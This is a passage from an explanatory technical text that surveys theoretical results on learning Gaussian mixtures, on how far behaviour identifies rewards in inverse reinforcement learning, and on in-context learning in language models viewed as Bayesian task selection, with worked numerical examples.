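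Real groups may not have a single aim at all. Aragam and Tai (2022), in *Tight Bounds on the Hardness of Learning Simple Nonparametric Mixtures*, allow the aims within each of two groups to follow any distribution over an interval, provided the two intervals don't overlap. Gaussian noise then blurs every record. Recovering each group's distribution of records to within ε takes on the order of

(1/ε)^(C log log(1/ε))

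records in the worst case, for some constant C. This is more than any polynomial in 1/ε but less than an exponential, though log log(1/ε) grows slowly, from 1.5 at ε = 1% to 2.6 at one in a million. Recovering the distribution of the aims themselves takes exponentially many records. If the gap between the intervals grows as the required error shrinks, the learner can sort the records into clusters and the cost becomes polynomial.

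### Prediction needs no separation

Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures*, study *density estimation*, in which the learner must find a distribution close to that of the pooled records but need not find the groups. They prove that this takes about kd²/ε² records, ignoring logarithms, however close together the groups are. If the noise in different measurements is independent, about kd/ε² records are enough. If the data do not come from an exact Gaussian mixture, the estimate's error is at most nine times that of the best Gaussian mixture, plus ε.

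Density estimation can succeed where recovery fails because mixtures that are hard to distinguish also give nearly the same predictions. For mixtures A and B with σ = 4 cm, the probability of any event concerning the next distance differs by at most 0.004 percentage points. A learner judged only by how well it predicts distances from the pooled group therefore loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong mixture, even though finding the right one would take billions of records.

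That changes if the learner has to predict something else, such as the average distance after everyone in the first group leaves. Mixture A then predicts 26.0 cm, and mixture B predicts 25.5 cm. Their predictions may also differ more for several passes by the same person than for one pass. A low error on pooled single records is no evidence that the learner can handle either case.

When the groups are well separated, good prediction can imply that the learner has recovered them. Kwon and Caramanis show that if the learner's estimate is a mixture of k spherical Gaussians, and its total variation distance from the truth is at most a quarter of the smallest group's share, then each estimated mean is close to a true one, with an error of at most a quarter of the smallest distance between true means. But a learner can also predict distances accurately with a smoothed histogram, which contains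 no groups to compare with the true ones.

### When the data suffice but computation is slow

These sample bounds assume unlimited computing time. Regev and Vijayaraghavan's method needs only polynomially many records when the separation between groups is above the √log k threshold, but its search for a starting point takes time exponential in k. The method of Ashtiani and colleagues also takes time exponential in k and d. A fast learner may therefore fail on data that contain enough information to identify the groups.

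*The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) reports that Liu and Li narrowed this gap in 2022 with a polynomial-time algorithm that works just above the threshold. The squared separation must exceed a constant times (log k)^(1+c) for some positive c, and the algorithm needs at least (dk)^(C/c) records, where C is a large constant. The exponent therefore grows as the separation gets closer to the threshold.

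Fast methods often rely on covariances, which may contain no information about the groups. If four equally large groups are centred one unit north, south, east and west of a point, the pooled data vary by the same amount in every direction, as they would in a single round cloud. An algorithm then has to use higher moments to find the groups, and these require more data.

Carpentier and Verzelen study how much data is needed by methods that compute *low-degree polynomials* of the data, such as averages, covariances and other low moments. They draw the k group means at random and consider cases with more groups than dimensions. For d = 100 dimensions and k = 316 groups, their formula gives about 100 million records at small separations, ignoring slowly growing factors. Without any limit on computation, around 5,500 records are enough to bring the required separation down to order √log k.

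Low-degree polynomials match the best known fast algorithms for many problems, so their failure on a problem is evidence that it is hard for fast algorithms in general. It isn't proof, and Carpentier and Verzelen note that a 2026 paper disproved the standard conjecture linking such failure to hardness.

Another approach restricts how the algorithm accesses the data. A *statistical-query* algorithm asks for the average of a function of its choice and receives an answer with limited error, without seeing individual records. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) studies lower bounds for such algorithms on Gaussian mixtures. Kwon and Caramanis describe such bounds for general non-spherical mixtures and leave open what they imply for spherical ones.

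Some limits apply only to one algorithm. *Is $\sqrt{d}$ Separation Necessary for Gradient EM to Learn Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that gradient expectation-maximisation, which improves its estimates in small steps, can fail to learn a mixture in less than exponential time when the separation is only d^(0.5−ε), for small ε and very large d. Other methods can succeed at far smaller separations, so this algorithm's failure does not necessarily mean there was too little data.

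### How far the analogy goes

Learning from real demonstrations can be easier or harder than in the Gaussian model. It can be easier because a single response from careful staff can eliminate a known rule, whereas a distance never completely rules out a group, since Gaussian curves overlap everywhere. It can be harder because pooled forward-or-leave responses may leave a mixture non-identifiable, whereas distances would identify it, though slowly.

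The shape of the noise also matters. Qiao and colleagues consider Laplace noise, which has a sharp central peak and obscures fine patterns less than Gaussian noise does. With Laplace noise in one dimension, the bound on their algorithm's running time grows like k³/Δ⁵, where Δ is the separation, so halving the separation multiplies the bound by only 32. The factor of 4,096 and the √log k threshold therefore don't apply to all demonstrators.

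When a learner has to infer both the groups' intentions and their shares, an error in one can hide an error in the other. This is why recovery takes so much data, and drawers A and B show that the reason doesn't depend on bell curves. Whatever the noise, if two mixtures are hard to tell apart even with many independent records, they make almost the same predictions about the next record.

The distance between intentions is the difference they make to the records, so more informative records can increase it. Averaging four independent passes by each person halves the standard deviation. Where Hardt and Price's twelfth power applies, this reduces the number of people needed by a factor of about 4,096 and the total number of passes by a factor of about 1,024. But averaging reduces only the variation between a person's passes. If someone always stays 3 cm farther away than the rest of their group,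 recording them again doesn't remove the difference.

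## Does knowing the behaviour reveal the goal behind it?

A learner that knows exactly how a demonstrator behaves in every situation may still not know the demonstrator's goal, because the same behaviour can serve more than one goal. The learner can copy the behaviour without knowing the goal, but it needs to know the goal if circumstances change.

A heater has two buttons. The left button makes the room warm for the next hour, and the right button makes it cool. A woman presses one of them every hour, and she presses left 80% of the time, whether the room is currently warm or cool. She may like warmth, or she may just find the left button easier to press because it is nearer to her chair.

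### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

We can model the heater as a Markov decision process with two states (warm and cool) and two actions (left and right). The *reward* r(s, a) represents the goal and is the number of points for taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a point is worth if it comes one step later. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

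To work backwards from the policy to the reward, inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how people get from goals to actions. One common assumption is that the demonstrator is *softly optimal*, meaning that she maximises her discounted reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. Better actions are then more likely but never certain. Let V(s) be the best total she can expect from state s, including the bonus, and let s′ be the next state. If we choose the unit of reward to give the bonus a weight of 1, then

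Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σₐ e^(Q(s, a)),

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Taking the logarithm of the last equation and substituting for Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that it can put any function v of the state in V's place and still get a reward that fits. With r defined in this way,

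Σₐ e^(r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]) = Σₐ π(a|s) e^(v(s)) = e^(v(s)),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines V, and for γ below 1 only one function does. A demonstrator with this reward would therefore have the value function v and exactly the policy that the learner observed.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of v.

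For the heater, let γ be 0.9, and let v be 0 in a cool room and c in a warm one. Ignoring a constant that has no effect, the formula gives a reward of c for each hour in a warm room and 1.39 − 0.9c for each press of the left button, where 1.39 is ln 4, the logarithm of the 80-to-20 odds. Every value of c fits the behaviour. The table shows two of these values, and what happens if an electrician swaps the wires so that the left button cools the room.

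| | She likes the left button (c = 0) | She likes warmth (c = 1.54) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing left | 1.39 | 0 |
| Reward for an hour in a warm room | 0 | 1.54 |
| Chance of pressing left, original wiring | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of pressing left, swapped wiring | 80% | 20% |

Any two rewards in this family differ by a term of the form w(s) − γE[w(s′)]. Adding such a term is called *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. After discounting, the additions along a run are w(s₀) − γw(s₁), then γw(s₁) − γ²w(s₂), and so on, so everything cancels except w(s₀). Every run from the same starting state therefore gains the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

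A perfect demonstrator would reveal even less. If the woman were strictly optimal and always pressed left, the learner would know only that left is at least as good as right. A reward of zero for everything would also fit her behaviour. Her occasional presses of the right button are useful because their frequency shows how strongly she prefers the left one.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the learner only has to run the same heater with the same wiring, it doesn't matter which of these rewards it picks, because they all lead to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test. Let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce, and g(R) be what the learner is meant to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

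The test has been applied to many kinds of data and many uses. For a softly optimal demonstrator in a fixed environment, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank all policies in the same order, so the learner can safely optimise any of these rewards.

A new environment can break this guarantee even if it differs only slightly. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. They prove that for any state and action whose consequences have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment. With the heater's original wiring, for example, pressing left never led to a cool room, so the data put no limit on the reward for pressing left and getting a cool room. After the swap, every press of the left button has that outcome. Their result relies on letting the reward depend on the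 next state, but the heater's two rewards disagree after the swap even though neither depends on it.

Other kinds of data leave different gaps. A learner could show the woman pairs of short clips and ask which she prefers. Skalse and colleagues show that if her answers are noisy in a particular way, with more mistakes when the clips are close in value, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparisons without mistakes determine less, because they reveal the order of her preferences but not their strength. The result assumes that she judges each clip by what happens in it. If she prefers a clip because of what would happen after it, her answers again fail to separate immediate from future rewards.

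### What narrows the set

Since the rewards in the table disagree after the swap, watching the woman use the rewired heater would settle the matter. Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the learner knows the policies of softly optimal demonstrators who have the same reward but face different transition probabilities, γ and T in one case and γ̃ and T̃ in the other. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the equation

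w(s) − γE_T[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃E_T̃[w̃(s′)] for all s and a

has no solution in which both w and w̃ vary from state to state. Such a solution would be a change to the reward that counts as shaping in both environments, and so would be invisible in both.

Changing only the discount factor can be enough to tell the two possible rewards apart. Suppose a second person has the same reward as the woman but a discount factor of 0.5. The second person will press left 68% of the time if the reward is for warmth and 80% of the time if it is for pressing the button. Adding more people with the same reward, discount factor and heater would not help, because they would all behave identically.

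Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be *ill-conditioned*, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Suppose the second heater has the original wiring but does the opposite of what the button says 5% of the time. A woman who likes warmth then presses left 77.7% of the time instead of 80%. The second heater still identifies the reward in principle, but by the earlier bound ½Bⁿ, it takes about 5,750 presses to choose between the two explanations with 5% error. With the wires fully swapped, 11 presses are enough.

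The learner can also narrow the set by assuming, for example, that the reward depends only on the state of the room. Then c must be 1.54 and the woman likes warmth. Cao and colleagues show more generally when a state-only assumption identifies the reward. With deterministic transitions, the condition is that the states form a single linked group, where two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state. In a large problem, the learner may discover that the assumption is false because no state-only reward fits the behaviour. In the heater example, a state-only reward always fits, so the learner would conclude that the woman likes warmth even if she only likes the button.

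A deadline can also help. Suppose the woman knows she is about to leave for good. Her last press can't bring her any warmth, so she presses left half the time if she likes warmth, but still 80% of the time if she likes the button. Cao and colleagues prove that if a reward stays the same throughout a fixed period, behaviour over that period identifies it up to a constant, provided the final reward is known and the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

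If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity returns at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the period, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. It provably finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time. They also look for rewards built from the fewest features, using an approximation.

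### Separating goals from mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrator is softly optimal, but real people make systematic errors. They misjudge risks, forget things and put off what they meant to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

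Suppose now that the woman warms the room every time, whichever button does it. At least four accounts of her fit.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| For a warm room | Chooses the best action |
| For a cool room | Chooses the worst action |
| None | Warms the room whatever the reward |
| 1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 otherwise | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

In fact any reward fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Observing her with more heaters would not help, since she would do the same thing with each of them under all four accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a machine trying to serve her does, its shortfall under some reward that fits will be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

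Favouring simple explanations may not lead a learner to reject these accounts, even though the second seems absurd and the last two seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can produce the policy with one more short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward"), so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two accounts take only a few lines to write once the policy is available. If that instruction and those lines each take 20 bits, the last two accounts are within 40 bits of the simplest pair possible.

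A realistic account probably needs far more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake, so the policy alone doesn't supply these details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but their case doesn't depend entirely on it. The account in which she wants a cool room and always chooses badly differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner. The two accounts are about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't choose between their opposite goals. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't change this.

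Shehab and colleagues could use simplicity to choose a reward because they had already fixed the planner. Simplicity fails when the learner has to infer both the reward and the planner.

### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring people's goals is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or an ordinary mistake. A learner also needs some of these *normative assumptions*, and it can't get them from behaviour alone.

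Inferring a goal from behaviour requires assumptions about how the person chooses actions, and a learner could get some of these from other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check in its code whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, we could look at what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that already relies on assumptions about people.

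A task with a known goal can also provide evidence about the planner. If someone asks the woman to warm the room and she does, this counts against the idea that she always chooses the worst action. This evidence helps only if she really adopted that goal and plans the same way when she pursues her own goals.

Other researchers have built particular errors into the model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work on people who discount the future hyperbolically (giving extra weight to the immediate present) and on people who are averse to risk. Another approach is to learn the planner from data, but Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried learning it in a separate step from the reward.

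No model of the demonstrator will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare three standard models by whether the learner still finds a reward that recommends the right behaviour when the model is wrong. The assumption of perfect optimality is highly sensitive to error. A *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the demonstrator favours better actions but judges them as if she would act perfectly from then on, tolerates at least moderate errors. Soft optimality falls in between. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions do.

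The heater example shows why the discount factor matters. A learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0.5 can explain the woman's 80% by a reward of 3.89 for pressing left and a penalty of 5 for each warm hour. The penalty comes an hour later, so it counts as 2.5 and leaves 1.39 in favour of left. But with her true discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 4.5 and the same reward favours the right-hand button, so the learner would recommend the wrong button even though the wiring hasn't changed. Shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor for which the learner computed them, so they can change which button is best when that factor is wrong.

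Skalse and Abate measure the size of such errors in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A model is ε-robust to a given kind of misspecification if the learnt reward is guaranteed to lie within ε of the true one despite it. They find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the learnt reward.

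These worst cases don't show how often such errors occur. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors, but also found that more accurate models reduced them. More data from the same demonstrator would not reduce them, just as more data didn't help the assistant whose list lacked the staff's rule.

### How many demonstrations it takes

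In practice the learner has to estimate the policy, and the reward depends on the policy's logarithm. If the woman presses left with probability p, the learner can estimate the log-odds from n presses with a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)). For p = 80%, the standard error after 1,000 presses is 0.08. The strength of a preference is harder to measure in good demonstrators, because they rarely press the other button. For p = 99%, the same precision takes about 16,000 presses.

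Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study this two-step procedure for a softly optimal demonstrator observed over one long run. Their learner first fits a policy by maximum likelihood, with a penalty for complexity, then uses least squares to pick one reward from the family that fits the policy. They bound the KL divergence between the estimated and true policies and use this to bound the error in the reward. They also prove a minimax lower bound on the worst-case error of any method. This lower bound holds for rewards with the same function v, so it measures the difficulty of estimating the policy, not the impossibility of finding v. Least squares picks a unique reward, but the demonstrator may have had a different one from the same family.

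*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how quickly the error in an inferred reward falls as demonstrations are added, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each recorded run has a fixed length. The learner chooses the weights that make the demonstrator's behaviour look least suboptimal. With n independent runs, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. The KL divergence between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's, minus the divergence that would remain with the best weights, falls at the same rate. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning guaranteed only 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold now takes ten times as many runs instead of a hundred times as many.

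The guarantee holds even if no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and it doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state often. When some weights do reproduce it and transitions are deterministic, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor. However, the error measure counts differences in the weights only to the extent that they affect behaviour. Two sets of weights that lead to the same policy count as equally good, so the 1/n rate doesn't remove the ambiguity that shaping leaves.

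Sometimes none of the demonstrators is close to optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume instead that someone can state how far each of them falls short. A reward remains in the *feasible set* if, for every demonstrator k, the best achievable return exceeds that demonstrator's return by at most ε_k. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. It is certain to shrink if

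ε′ < α / m,

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's stated shortfall, m is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of (discounted) time that the new one spends on other pairs. With 20 pairs visited so far and 40% of the time spent on new ones, the stated shortfall has to be below 0.02. (Rewards are scaled so that they add up to 1 over all pairs, which is why the number is so small.)

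Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the ideal policy can fall short under any reward still in the set. The first applies if some average of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to ideal. If that average differs from the ideal by a total of 0.1 in the time spent on each pair, and the average stated shortfall is 0.05, the ideal policy falls short by at most 0.15. The second applies even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. A poor demonstrator can still rule out many rewards if the stated shortfall is accurate, because it excludes every reward under which that person would have done worse than stated, and finitely many such demonstrators are enough. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where standard maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error even when the first bound is arbitrarily small.

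These theorems take each demonstrator's long-run behaviour as known, so they concern the number of demonstrators, not the number of recordings. They also fail if a stated shortfall is too small, since that could exclude the true reward. A reward that is the same for everything always remains in the set, because nobody falls short under it.

The learner may therefore still have to choose a reward from the set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider learners that must act in a new environment without further data. They recommend minimising the average shortfall over a bounded part of the set, because picking any reward that fits is too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. The learner can do this by planning for the average reward, or *centroid*, since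 a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. The usual choice is to weight all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, but this favours some policies before the learner has seen any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli propose weights that avoid this bias, derive a formula for the resulting centroid, and give an efficient method for estimating it from recorded demonstrations.

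A centroid is an average, so it may not match anyone's goal. Averaging the two rewards in the heater's table gives 0.69 for pressing left and 0.77 for a warm hour. After the wires are swapped, pressing left earns 0.69 at once, and pressing right earns 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69 through the warmth that follows. The learner would therefore be indifferent between the buttons, even though the woman would clearly prefer one of them under either reward.

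## How do examples in a prompt select a task in a language model?

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of documents. If someone then writes a few worked examples and leaves the last one unfinished, the model often completes it in the same way without being retrained. This ability is called *in-context learning*. The learners in earlier sections were given a list of candidate rules and a prior probability for each. On one influential account, a language model acquires both through pretraining.

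### Pretraining text as a mixture of tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who writes that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies often move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model trained on many of them can predict the next word better if it identifies the text as a biography.

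In the theory, every pretraining document comes from a hidden *concept*, or task, which determines how its text unfolds. The pretraining text is therefore a mixture, with the tasks as its components. A model that has learned this mixture perfectly predicts

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all tasks. Examples in the prompt act through the second factor, by shifting weight towards the tasks that make them probable.

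Prompts don't look like pretraining documents. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between two examples is improbable under every task, and it may be slightly less improbable under a wrong task than under the intended one. Xie and colleagues therefore require the KL divergence between the intended task and each rival, summed over the tokens of one example, to exceed a fixed allowance for the joins. If this condition holds and the intended task is in the mixture, the model's answers become the best possible as the number of examples goes to infinity.

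A rival that fails this condition must be close to the intended task. For these rivals, Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining prediction error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example. The model may never settle on the intended task, but the tasks it can't rule out give similar outputs.

They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens from an artificial mixture of five tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the pretraining data contained only one task, and when the prompts came from five tasks outside the mixture.

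### A bound for a finite number of examples

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave the first guarantees for a finite number of examples. Their mixture can contain almost any kind of task, and their model only has to learn the mixture approximately. Each example has T tokens, the last of which is the label, and a newline separates consecutive examples. Their assumptions involve three constants.

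| Constant | Assumption | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Under each task, texts on either side of a newline are independent to within a factor of c₁ | Evidence from separate examples multiplies |
| c₂ | Under each task, every token always has a probability above c₂ | No strange join makes the prompt impossible |
| c₃ | Every task has a prior probability of at least c₃ | The intended task is not too rare to find |

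The proof compares the probability of the whole prompt under a wrong task with its probability under the intended one. If the examples were fully independent, the logarithm of this ratio would fall by the KL divergence per example, on average. The joins can push it back up, but by no more than 4 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) per example. The proof also allows for bad luck in the choice of examples, at a cost of up to half the KL divergence. With enough examples, k, the ratio is then below

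exp(−(k/2) × [KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂))])

with probability at least 1 − δ. To bring it below ε, k has to exceed the larger of

16T² ln(1/δ) ln²(1/c₂) / KL² and 2 ln(1/ε) / [KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂))].

The intended task's prior is at least c₃, so a small enough ratio outweighs any initial advantage of the wrong tasks. The model's predictions then come almost entirely from the intended task. The model predicts that task's most probable label as long as that label's probability under the task exceeds every other label's by at least 4(1 − c₁²). This margin is about 8 percentage points if c₁ is 0.99 and 76 points if c₁ is 0.9.

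The number of examples required is polynomial in the relevant quantities, but it can be large. In a toy language with c₁ = 0.99, c₂ = 0.1, 30 tokens per example and a rival 25 nats away, a single example would typically be decisive, but the formula requires 366 to bring the ratio below 1% with 95% confidence. The formula is better evidence of how the requirement grows than of how many examples a model needs.

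### Close neighbours fall outside the guarantee

The exponential bound shrinks only if the KL divergence to every other task exceeds 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)). The main theorem states this condition without the factor of 8, but its proof relies on the lemma that includes it, so the proof as written needs the larger threshold.

The neighbouring tasks in the inbox example meet neither threshold. The safety rule and the anger rule apply to the same messages and differ only in the label. Since the label is one token with a probability between c₂ and 1, it can provide at most ln(1/c₂) nats of evidence, which is never more than ln(1/(c₁c₂)). So no two tasks that differ only in how they label the same inputs can satisfy even the weaker condition.

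With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ must be below 1/50,000, because the probabilities add up to 1. The larger threshold is then more than 86 nats per example, whereas a random message from the inbox gives 0.035. A model may still be able to distinguish the two rules, because the allowance for joins covers the worst case, in which every join favours the wrong task, and real joins may favour neither.

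Wies and colleagues prove that their result still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped. This is possible only because the inputs identify the task, so the result can't apply to tasks that differ only in their labels. If two tasks have the same inputs and opposite labels, replacing every label with the result of a coin toss gives their prompts the same distribution, and no learner could tell them apart.

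In an experiment by Min and colleagues, random labels barely reduced the accuracy of in-context learning. Wies and colleagues cite this result and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. In the inbox example, a list of complaints marked "forward" or "leave" may be enough for a model to identify the task as sorting mail. Choosing between the safety rule and the anger rule, however, depends on the labels of the few messages that the two rules would label differently.

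### What a common neighbour costs

In Tong and colleagues' version of the theory, examples are independent once the task is fixed, so there is no allowance for joins. Any positive KL divergence is then enough, and close neighbours are back within reach. As noted earlier, the closest rival determines how fast the weight on wrong tasks falls. The proof guarantees an exponential rate of at least half the KL divergence to that rival. If most rivals are 2 nats away but one is 0.05 nats away, the rate is 0.025 per example, and each tenfold reduction takes up to 92 more examples. (The half is slack in the proof, which doesn't say how many examples it takes before this rate applies.)

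The intended task may also have a lower prior probability than its alternative. Suppose that forwarding angry messages is 1,000 times as common in the pretraining text as forwarding safety reports, and that each example gives 0.05 nats of evidence for the safety rule. By the earlier formula for posterior odds, reaching odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the safety rule takes ln 1,000 + ln 19 ≈ 9.85 nats, or about 197 examples on average.

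| Evidence per example | Examples needed from even prior odds | Examples needed if the neighbour is 1,000 times commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 59 | 197 |
| 0.5 nats | 6 | 20 |
| 1.76 nats (a calm safety report, with 10% slips) | 2 | 6 |

Making the neighbouring task a million times more common would raise the number of examples needed from 197 to only about 335. The evidence in each example matters more. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris, which fit both "capital" and "largest city". If the prompt only added more such pairs, the model's answer for the USA would still depend on the prior. Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul rule out "capital" immediately.

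In another test of the theory, the model had to name a sport associated with a country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports as examples, and others used sports that fitted several possible rules. With eight examples, accuracy was 56% for the distinctive sports and 16% for the ambiguous ones in one Qwen3 model, and 60% and 20% in a larger one. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but accuracy doesn't measure how many nats each example provided.

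### Instructions the model has not seen with the task

Users usually write an instruction as well as examples, and the instruction can favour the wrong task. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. Tong and colleagues call an instruction *unsupported* if it never accompanied the intended task in pretraining. Strictly applied, Bayes' theorem would then give the intended task zero probability, however many examples the prompt contained.

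A trained model assigns some score even to an unfamiliar instruction. Tong and colleagues construct such a score by smoothly extending a familiar instruction's score to the unfamiliar one, through the space in which the model represents words. The resulting penalty is finite, and it doesn't grow with the number of examples if the user writes the instruction once or copies the same one into every example. Offsetting a penalty of 5 nats, for instance, would take another 100 examples at 0.05 nats each.

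Varying an unfamiliar instruction between examples is worse than repeating it, because each new instruction can add a penalty. If each example adds 0.05 nats of evidence for the intended task but its instruction subtracts 0.08, adding more examples strengthens the wrong task. Tong and colleagues tested for this difference with three-digit addition, using prompts with up to 50 examples whose answers were sums but whose operator was wrong. The model's probabilities for the correct digits gradually settled when every example used a multiplication sign, but kept fluctuating when the wrong operator varied between examples.

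These guarantees concern an ideal predictor, and a real model can differ from it. In small models for which the ideal could be calculated, the largest gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the ideal ones was about 0.1 for an instruction close to familiar ones, after either 1 or 64 examples. For the most distant instruction, the largest gap was over 0.5, and more examples did not reduce it.

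### Memorised tasks and general solutions

So far the intended task has been in the pretraining mixture. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model can handle tasks outside that mixture. In one of its settings, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the model predicts the next ball. A *memorising predictor* infers which of the D urns the balls came from. A *generalising predictor* assumes that any mix of colours is possible and estimates the mix from the balls drawn so far.

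The trained models behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few urns and like the generalising one when there were many. With an intermediate number of urns, a model often generalised at first and later switched to memorising. The same pattern appeared in linear regression and in a classification task.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between fit and simplicity. They model the log-odds of memorising against generalising as

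γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α are fitted, as is one more constant inside ΔC. Early in training, the simpler general solution wins. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising solution counts for more, but a larger D makes that solution more complex and delays the switch. This model predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression. Wider networks memorised more.

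*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the amounts of data from first principles. It adapts the urn setting to documents. There are D topics, each with random word frequencies over a vocabulary of K words, and all the words in a document are drawn from one topic. The paper calls the memorising predictor *specialised* because it stores the topics rather than the individual training documents.

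| | Specialised predictor | In-context predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns in training | The D topics | A rule for turning word counts into predictions |
| Training words needed | On the order of DK | On the order of K²/(2G) |
| Words needed in the prompt | On the order of log D | Many more than K |
| Works on new topics | No | Yes |

G is the average information, in nats, that the earlier words in a document give about the next word. The in-context predictor estimates each word's probability by adding one to its count and dividing by t + K, where t is the number of words so far and K is the vocabulary size. Its average loss exceeds the minimum by about (K − 1)/(2t) nats. With a vocabulary of 32 words and 512 topics, the predictor needs about 310 words of context to get within 0.05 nats of the minimum, while picking out a known topic takes on the order of ln 512 ≈ 6 words.

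Known topics are this easy to pick because random topics are far apart, differing by about 1 nat per word. If two topics differed by only 0.05 nats per word, it would take about 59 words to reach odds of 19 to 1, as in the table of examples above.

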